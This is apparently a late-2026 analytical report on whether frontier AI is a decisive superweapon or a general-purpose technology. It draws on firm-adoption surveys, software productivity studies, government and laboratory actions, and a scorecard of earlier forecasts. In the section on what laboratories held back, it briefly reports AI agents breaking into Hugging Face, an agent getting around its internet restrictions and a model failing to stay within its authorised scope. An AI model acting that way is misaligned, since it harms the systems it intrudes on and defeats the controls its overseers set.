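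Pruet and colleagues claim that the boundary between narrow and general models is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. They argue from recent AI research that deep learning (the method behind modern AI) solves any problem where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data, and that researchers can put a surprising number of human thinking tasks in that form. A planner could use one general model to read intercepts, compare routes and write code, where armies once needed a separate program for each.

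Frontier models are already used in headquarters, where much of the work involves text, code and data. They are less likely to run on board a cheap drone, which has little power and can't rely on a link to a data centre. But they could still help engineers write the drone's software or label its training images. If one army could retrain its drones every week while its opponent needed months to change its camouflage, a lead in frontier models could give that army an advantage on the battlefield, even if the drones themselves ran only very small models.

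Frontier models could also add to military power through research on new weapons. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend about $1 million to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. They think AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or less than a dollar each. Even if only one in a million of the agents' ideas were as good as the team's, the agents would be cheaper. This works only where testing an idea costs almost nothing. Generous and colleagues believe designing explosive charges and detecting submarines could qualify, but a new detector would still need trials at sea.

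But their best examples of AI speeding up science come from specialised models. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and FourCastNet simulates weather up to 45,000 times faster than older methods. General models may eventually do such work themselves, but they could also build and run specialised tools, as researchers do.

Pruet and colleagues estimate that in a single day American AI chips could generate several times as much text as all the books ever published, yet this capacity has not changed the foundations of national power. They leave open whether the models are still too weak or people have not learned to use them, as with the first electric motors in factories. Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Even an army that fully absorbed AI would still face the limits in the table's last column.

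Physical systems change even more slowly. Generous and colleagues note that the first Columbia-class missile submarine, begun in 2020, should be finished in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They fear that an adversary with AI could find weaknesses faster than the United States can rebuild its forces. But that adversary would also have to turn its discoveries into working weapons, so slow construction also protects the defender by delaying the attacker.

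### The military result that would favour a superweapon world

The evidence that frontier AI is a superweapon would be strong if a state used a frontier model to disarm a prepared major power within days, and that power could not recover despite having models only a few months older. Investigators would also need to show that the model caused the result, for instance that it located nearly all the mobile launchers that earlier systems had missed. Striking thousands of targets in a weaker country is much weaker evidence, because the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 won overwhelmingly without any frontier model.

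No AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority is publicly known. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of none, but added that this should not reassure anyone, because a country that made one would keep it secret. A war is harder to hide, and the war in Iran has not produced such a breakthrough either.

The stalemate in Iran is modest evidence against the superweapon view, because its proponents expect decisive power only from later systems. If an analyst starts with a 20% probability that frontier AI is a superweapon, and thinks a stalemate had a 70% chance of happening if it is and a 90% chance if it is a general-purpose technology, the likelihood ratio is 0.78 and her estimate falls to 16%. A later campaign against a similar opponent could raise her estimate again if a newer model found mobile launchers before their crews could move them,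 with no more aircraft or sensors than American forces had in 2026.

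## How fast AI spreads through the economy

If frontier AI is a general-purpose technology, most of its effect on national power should come through ordinary firms using it to produce more. By autumn 2026, about a quarter of American firms were using AI. Far fewer had reorganised their work around it, and national productivity was growing no faster than its average rate since 2019.

### From access to measured output

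An employee can get access to a frontier model in minutes. They start trying it a little later, because someone has to think of a task worth trying. Regular use takes longer still, because people have to learn which of the model's answers they can trust. The firm then has to change who does what and who checks it, which can take years because everyone still has their old job to do. Output rises last, because the firm also has to find customers for the extra output.

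Electrification is the standard comparison. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David noted that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Their share passed half around 1920, just before factories saw the gains from rearranging their floors that Ding and Dafoe describe.

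Reorganising can even make a firm look less productive at first. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 100 units a year, and five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Measured output per worker falls to 95, because statisticians count the hours of those five but not the better methods they are building. If the new methods raise everyone's output by 10%, it then rises to 110. Measured productivity falls 5% and then rises 16%, although the real improvement was 10%.

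The J-curve is also a convenient excuse for disappointing figures. A firm whose reorganisation is failing looks just like one whose reorganisation will succeed next year, so those figures alone can't show that a boom is coming.

### How many firms use AI

Lack of access hardly slows the spread of AI any more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

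The best evidence on firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks on whether they have recently used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% at the end of September. If the share keeps rising by eight points a year, half of American firms will be using AI by late 2029.

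Older figures are not comparable because the survey question changed in November 2025, from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025 under the old question. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to almost double within months, but much of that jump came from the new wording. The old series could also mislead in the other direction. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) recalls a September 2025 chart that appeared to show large companies losing interest in AI. Under the new question, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose steadily through 2026, to 40.7%.

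Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms were using AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. In a different survey from November 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Some of them had probably started before their employer did, or without telling it. The Census figures are also limited by a low response rate of about one business in ten.

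Businesses have become good at predicting their own AI use. A government working paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with their actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. A sudden rise in adoption would therefore probably appear in firms' plans first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share planning to use AI at 20% to 23% between December 2025 and May 2026, only slightly above the share already using it.

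### More agents, no more profit

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but the share who said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%.

Agents have also not spread far within organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling them in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing. More than a third of the survey's 1,719 respondents worked for billion-dollar organisations. This skew towards big companies probably helps explain why almost nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI, a far higher share than the Census found.

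The flat 37% is weaker evidence of disappointment than it seems. It counts firms with any profit effect, so it would not change if a firm's gain from AI tripled. Competition can also keep real productivity gains from raising profits, because if every accounting firm does audits in half the time, clients may soon pay half as much.

Small firms use AI widely but mostly in limited ways. In August 2026, 86% of the alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses said they used it, up from 56% in 2024, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who sign up for a business course are probably keener on new tools than most, so the gap between use and full integration is more informative than either figure alone.

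### What happens to the extra code

Software is where AI has gone furthest, and programmers leave detailed records, so the later steps are easiest to study there.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are packaged changes to a program that colleagues can review before they go in. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The study had records on 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

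AI does not explain all of that. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, with most of the gain building up gradually as people used the tools more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also say the company was so favourable to AI that their results are better read as an upper bound than as an industry average.

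The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. The total volume to review roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company turned to AI reviewers, which went from covering about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share with a human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes later, though this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands two years later.

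That company reorganised an important part of its work within ten months, far faster than any factory rearranged its floor for electric motors. But AI helped much less with old software, which banks and ministries use a great deal of. When developers adopted AI, output rose 44% in code repositories started since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code reaches anyone. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The effects shrink at almost every stage between a line of code and a release, meaning a finished version that others can install:

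| Stage | Effect of autocomplete (2022) | Effect of agents that work alongside the developer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The paper's headline result is that all AI tools together raise commits by 180% and releases by 30%. This slightly overstates the gap, because the 180% includes agents that work alone, which can't publish a release. Without those agents, commits rise by about 140% and releases by 30%, so the gain still shrinks considerably between commits and releases.

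Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort, and one is a poor substitute for the other. If human effort stays fixed and g is the factor by which the previous stage grew, their estimates imply:

growth factor at a stage = (0.75 × g^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, which implies a 1.54-fold increase in the number of files, close to the measured 1.51. Even if AI could write unlimited code, the number of files would grow by a factor of 1.59 at most, and releases, four stages later, would rise by only about 9%. Agents have already done better than that because they also help with the later stages. If AI learned to review, test and publish as well as people do, the ceiling would disappear, so the modest gains of 2025 are a poor guide to what would happen then.

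New apps have multiplied in some of the big app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. These data exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer blames ways of working that predate AI, and suggests smaller teams and more people on the final stages.

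The two studies also offer evidence on how long the lags will last. Output kept rising in one study, but He and colleagues could not tell whether this was because developers had learned to use AI or because the models had improved. Demirer and colleagues think agents' effects grew mainly because the models improved. If so, part of the gain comes with each new model and doesn't require years of practice.

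### Productivity and jobs

American productivity, meaning output per hour worked, was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The timing of this improvement doesn't fit AI well. Nearly half of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT, and productivity growth slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, as AI agents arrived, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

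Productivity figures are too noisy to rule out a moderate effect from AI. Firms that use AI employ about 32% of workers. If AI saved half the people in those firms 5% of their working time, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.8%, or less than 0.3 points a year over three years. Ordinary yearly swings in productivity growth are three times as large. Quarterly figures are even noisier. Annualised growth was 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, and the first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.4%, which the government later revised to 2.1%.

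The clearest sign of AI in employment data is among young workers. In an August 2026 update titled *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The competing explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Companies that cut back usually stop hiring beginners first, and many beginners in exposed jobs were programmers.

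In their original 2025 study, the Stanford group allowed for this by comparing exposed and unexposed jobs within the same company. That removes the effect of a hiring freeze that affects everyone, but not of one that falls mainly on junior programmers. Both causes probably contribute. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off, and skipped hires would hurt beginners most. Job losses seem rare. Among AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% reported no change in their workforce, and the rest were almost as likely to have added staff as to have cut staff.

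### Why slow adoption barely favours either view

Slow adoption is expected if AI is a general-purpose technology, but it is only weak evidence against AI being a superweapon, because a superweapon doesn't need wide adoption. A laboratory could automate its research, and a government could use the result to break into a rival's command networks, even if most businesses had not adopted AI. An analyst might put the probability of adoption this slow at 90% if AI is a general-purpose technology and 80% if it is a superweapon. If she had started with a 20% probability that AI is a superweapon, she would lower it to 18%.

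Slow adoption is almost no evidence against the version of Aschenbrenner's argument that relies on hacking. It is slightly stronger evidence against his scenario of robot factories building billions of drones, because those factories would need the same suppliers, permits and power connections that slow everyone else down.

The sudden replacement of whole occupations would be more informative. If the number of people in customer support or bookkeeping fell by half within a year at many unrelated firms, while the amount of work done stayed the same, firms would be putting AI straight into existing jobs without redesigning anything. The main reason to expect long lags would then be gone, and a government could staff a weapons programme the same way. This would favour the superweapon view only modestly if rival countries could buy the same AI workers, and much more if they could not. The 19%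 gap among young workers is far from such a collapse, and it opened over several years.

Large gains that stayed inside AI laboratories would also favour the superweapon view. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice its old pace, while national productivity grows by about 2% a year. This gap could be an ordinary lag, because laboratories are bound to adopt their own tools early, and a delay of a year or two would be normal for a general-purpose technology. The software company that He and colleagues studied raised its output substantially within ten months using tools that anyone could buy, which suggests that gains in coding do spread. The gap would be much harder to explain as a lag if laboratories kept accelerating for several more years while software firms with the same models, generous budgets and reorganised teams made no gains.

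## What the actions of governments and laboratories reveal about their beliefs

Governments and AI laboratories know things about frontier AI that outsiders don't, and they have to risk money and security on what they expect from it. If they expect a superweapon, they should behave differently than if they expect a general-purpose technology like electricity.

### Reading beliefs from costly actions

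Politicians can call AI decisive without believing it, because they risk almost nothing by saying so. Giving up billions in chip sales is much better evidence of belief, but only if nothing else explains the decision. Profit, fear of lawsuits, publicity and domestic politics often explain such actions.

Suppose that believing in the superweapon view would lead an actor to do something with probability b, and that other motives would lead it to do the same thing with probability m. If the two work independently:

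likelihood ratio for the belief = (m + b × (1 − m)) / m

If b is 60% and m is 10%, the ratio is 6.4, so the action is good evidence of the belief. If m rises to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.6, and at 80% it is 1.15, so the action is hardly evidence of the belief.

If the actor does not act, the ratio is 1 − b, or 0.4 here, whatever the other motives are. Inaction can therefore be more informative than action, provided a believer would have acted. Legal obstacles lower b, as does an expectation that decisive AI is still years away.

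If a leading government believed frontier AI was a superweapon, it would probably nationalise its laboratories or seal them off, and stop selling advanced chips to rivals even if the losses were large. A government that was behind and believed the same would prepare to sabotage the leader or press for a binding treaty with inspections. A laboratory with this belief would keep its best systems to itself and give up the revenue. No actor would do all of this, since racing and signing a treaty are nearly opposite responses to the same belief.

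### A Manhattan Project with a small budget

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI-assisted science. The order, published in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The Genesis Mission is much smaller than the Manhattan Project relative to the American economy. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, or roughly $125 billion at today's GDP. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. Even if they spent it all in one year, that would be about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's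 AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators proposed about $468 million for Genesis work.

The Department of Energy is spending the Genesis Mission's money on ordinary science. In October it gave $159 million to 12 projects on subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and rare earths, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). About 70 organisations have joined a consortium to help. The programme's director calls it a decade-long endeavour, and one of its goals is to double the productivity of American research. A government that saw AI as a general-purpose technology would do all of this. The comparison with the atomic bomb may be meant mostly to impress Congress, though it has had little success there.

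The small budget is weaker evidence than the choice of projects, because a government that expected a superweapon could let companies pay for it and take control later. That option did not exist in 1942, when nobody was building atomic bombs privately. Alphabet alone plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026.

### Chips for China

Two weeks after the Genesis order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than those the company had previously been allowed to sell there. A president who thought computing power would soon decide the balance of power would be unlikely to agree to this. Supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which makes sense only if the competition will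 last for years.

In November 2026, however, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or one two-thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

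This is a serious denial measure that will cost American companies sales, but it has gaps that someone who feared a Chinese superweapon would probably have closed. It exempts the recommender systems that shops and social networks use, and officials will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

The timing suggests a domestic motive too. The rule came a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). Even an administration that saw AI as an ordinary technology would have wanted to look tough after that scandal.

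Officials in the Trump administration also disagree with one another. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* attributes the latest restrictions to these divisions. According to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026), Trump helped Huang get his job back and is considering a government stake in Nvidia, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent opposes. A stake would give the government a financial interest in selling more chips, even as it restricts them, so it makes little sense to attribute a single belief to "Washington".

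### Who controls the American laboratories?

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on the department's use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened both to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act and to declare it a supply chain risk. He pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as essential and the other treats it as a danger. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, but American forces still used Claude in the Iran war. A government that expected Anthropic to build a superweapon would have been more likely to seize the company than to try to do without it. The quarrel looks more like a dispute over who sets the terms of a contract, made worse by politics.

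In June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. This was much closer to sealing a laboratory. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*).

According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), the government seems to have feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards and access stronger hacking abilities. A fear of AI as a cyber weapon fits the mixed world as well as the superweapon one. Lingering hostility towards Anthropic may also have contributed to the order. The order did not keep Anthropic's best models off the market for long, since the company released Fable 5.1 in September.

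Trump has also talked about the government owning stakes in the laboratories. In June he proposed making them "a partnership in this revolution" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Asked later about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", and pointed to the government's investment in Intel as a model (CoinGape, *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government owns about 10% of Intel but has no seat on its board, an arrangement suited to sharing in profits rather than controlling a weapon. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposes even this kind of stake (BOL News, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*).

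The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the government gained no power to stop a training run or take over a model. The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were hostile to data centres, so both sides had good reason to be seen doing something.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on 4 October, takes its name from this change of vocabulary. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the new term has no technical definition yet. The Force's head, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and he sounds as if he holds the superweapon view. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to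 Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). But so far the Force is a committee, whose other leaders include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and its first task is to write a report within 120 days. The report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend something costly.

### Talking to Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).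 He also said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

All of this is weak evidence of what either side believes. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 because they took each other's weapons seriously, but countries also exchange warnings about epidemics and aircraft. Trump and Xi also had a trade truce to protect, which gave them a reason to cooperate whatever they believed about AI. A treaty with inspections and a limit on computing power would be stronger evidence, because both sides would have to give something up. Trump ruled out such a treaty at the Asia-Pacific summit the same week, when he said the United States would oppose any global regulation that might "control or stifle" AI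 (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

### China bets on adoption

China's policy seems to prioritize the widespread use of AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Slow growth and an ageing workforce would justify such a plan even if Beijing saw AI as a superweapon, and a secret military project could run alongside it.

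Xi also promotes open-source AI. In 2026 he proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, and told an audience in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", The Daily Jagran reports. This is some evidence that China's government does not expect its models to be decisive soon, since a state would be unlikely to give such models away. But the models Chinese companies have been giving away are months behind the frontier, and releasing them wins users abroad and undercuts American prices. Alibaba kept its best model of May closed. Openness is a sensible strategy for a follower, and it could end if China took the lead.

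China's chip policy suggests that its government does not expect a decisive AI race within two or three years. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell, and in January 2026 customs officials reportedly held up the H200 before the government approved some purchases. A government that expected such a race should have bought every chip it could get, but China accepted a shortage to build up its own chip industry, which takes longer to produce results. Fear of hidden backdoors or another American embargo may explain part of this, but Chinese companies still wanted the chips enough to rent them abroad.

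China has also held back its best means of retaliation against the chip rule, which is to restrict the rare earths that American industry needs. At the time of the November summit, it had only threatened countermeasures. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the trade truce. Preserving the truce would be a poor reason to hold back if Chinese leaders thought the rule might make them lose a race for world domination.

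Some Chinese actions fit the superweapon view. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The stated worries were that the travellers might leak secrets or that American officials might detain them as bargaining chips, but China would have both worries about any important industry.

### What the laboratories held back

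When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking skill, it gave up revenue from what was probably the best model in the world. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit. Protecting the world's software from a sudden wave of attacks was a good reason for the restriction. Anthropic also had commercial reasons, since being blamed for such attacks would have been expensive and calling a product too dangerous to sell is excellent publicity. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use for hacking. That fits a company that wanted to give defenders a head start much better than one that wanted to keep the power for itself.

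After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

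Two weeks is more than a quarter of the seven weeks a model typically spends at the top, so these pauses were a real sacrifice. But they are poor evidence for the superweapon view. A company that expected the first to finish to rule the world would have been reluctant to stop, unless it was even more afraid of losing control of its own systems. OpenAI also had legal reasons to pause, since it faced investigations and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November.

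Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company would want this exception if it feared that a less careful rival would build a superweapon first, but also if it didn't want to lose customers.

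In September, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to match it. Letting outside evaluators watch its research is a sacrifice for a laboratory, but a much smaller one than slowing down alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is even weaker evidence, because signing a letter commits nobody to anything. Michael suspects that some of those who warn about AI are creating fear in ways that would benefit established companies. His suspicion is fair for rules that only rich laboratories could afford to follow, but a general slowdown would hurt the leaders most.

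### Anthropic goes public

On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to list on a stock exchange. It raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private placements with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Raising the money fits either view, since Anthropic would need to pay for computing whether it was building a superweapon or selling software. The public listing is harder to reconcile with a plan to keep the best systems secret, because a listed company has to report its results every quarter and answer to shareholders who want revenue. Anthropic accepted these obligations weeks after warning that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

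Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, or about $1.9 billion. Their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at that price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they kept almost 99% of it. They evidently expect the company to do well, but most founders do, and selling much more at once could have alarmed investors.

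Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Few companies have ever given prospective shareholders such a warning, but American companies list every risk they can think of because investors can sue over one they left out. Amodei and his colleagues had also been saying similar things for years before they had anything to sell.

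### Strong words and ordinary deeds

Governments and laboratories talk as if AI might decide everything. In September, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Yet the United States sold China advanced chips and left its laboratories in private hands, China passed up chips it could have bought, and the laboratories sold their best models within months. Most of the exceptions that required a sacrifice concern hacking or loss of control. Governments and laboratories seem to believe in something like the mixed world. The American chip rule is the main exception, but a long economic rivalry would also justify it.

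Governments may be waiting because their officials expect decisive power only after AI takes over AI research, in which case they have no need to nationalise anything yet. But securing a laboratory against foreign spies or negotiating a treaty takes years, so officials who expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 should have started by now.

Even a clearly revealed belief would be only weak evidence about AI itself. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of coming to believe that AI is a superweapon if it is one, and a 30% chance if AI is a general-purpose technology. The action in the first example, which had a likelihood ratio of 6.4 for the belief, then has a probability of 37% if AI is a superweapon and 26% if it is a general-purpose technology. Its likelihood ratio for whether AI is a superweapon is therefore only 1.4.

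Inaction is even weaker evidence. If a government that believed AI was a superweapon had a 30% chance of doing something drastic by late 2026, the absence of drastic action has a likelihood ratio of 0.93. An analyst who started with a 20% probability for the superweapon world would lower it to 19%.

A laboratory's beliefs deserve more weight than a government's if they rest on models and data that nobody else has seen. Anthropic, for example, knows what it redacted from METR's study. But many officials and executives read the same benchmark scores as everyone else, so an analyst who has already counted those scores should not count beliefs based on them as further evidence.

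## How predictions made in 2023 and 2024 had fared by late 2026

Laboratories and governments show what they expect by how they act, but some forecasters made dated predictions. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions of those who see frontier AI as a superweapon with those of people who see it as a general-purpose technology.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, both in the race camp, expected AI to overtake human experts within a few years. The other camp is more mixed. In a memo leaked in May 2023, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a Google engineer argued that open models would erode the big laboratories' advantage. In March 2024, Gary Marcus listed what he expected by the end of that year. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI scaling myths" in June 2024, the same month as Aschenbrenner's series. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated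 AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Jeffrey Ding's book on the rise of great powers came out the same year.

### The scoring rule

Each claim has to come from the forecaster's own words in 2023 or 2024, and outsiders have to be able to check it. A claim is met if it came true by its deadline, partly met if only part of it did, and missed if none of it did. A claim whose deadline falls after November 2026 is not yet due, whatever its prospects. A claim with no deadline gets a mark only if it described a change already under way.

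Hedged claims are the hardest to score. In October 2024, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer, which no outcome could refute. A month later, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the pace of progress "does make you think that we'll get there by 2026 or 2027" (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). This second statement is also hedged, but it includes a deadline.

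Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, uses a more generous rule. He credits Aschenbrenner with predicting models that think at length before they answer, which OpenAI released a few months later. Aschenbrenner did describe such models well, but the passage Dubach quotes is a question that begins "What if", so it could not have turned out wrong.

| Claim | Deadline | Situation in late November 2026 | Mark |
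|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AI masters GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science | One or two model generations | The best score had risen from about 60% to 94% | Met |
| Aschenbrenner: the largest cluster equals 1 million H100 chips and draws 1 gigawatt | About 2026 | Colossus 2 equals 1.5 million and draws about 0.95 gigawatts | Met |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment reaches $500 billion a year | About 2026 | It was approaching $1 trillion | Met |
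| Aschenbrenner: a big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI products | Mid-2026 | No company is known to have done so by then | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner: laboratories, countries, and open and closed models move much further apart | About mid-2026 | Leads were still weeks or months | Missed |
| Aschenbrenner: American laboratories leak key breakthroughs to China | Mid-2026 | There was no public proof either way | None |
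| Aschenbrenner: AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | AI did much of the engineering, but people chose the questions | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: the US government has an AGI project | 2028 | Laboratories were private and competing | Not yet due |
| Amodei: AI scores 90% on SWE-bench, a programming test | November 2025 | The best score at the deadline was about 81% | Missed |
| Amodei: a cluster costs more than $10 billion | 2026 | Colossus 2 probably cost well over that | Met |
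| Amodei: powerful AI exists | End of 2027 | AI still did poorly at open-ended research | Not yet due |
| Google memo: open models are rapidly closing the gap | None | They were still about four months behind | Partly met |
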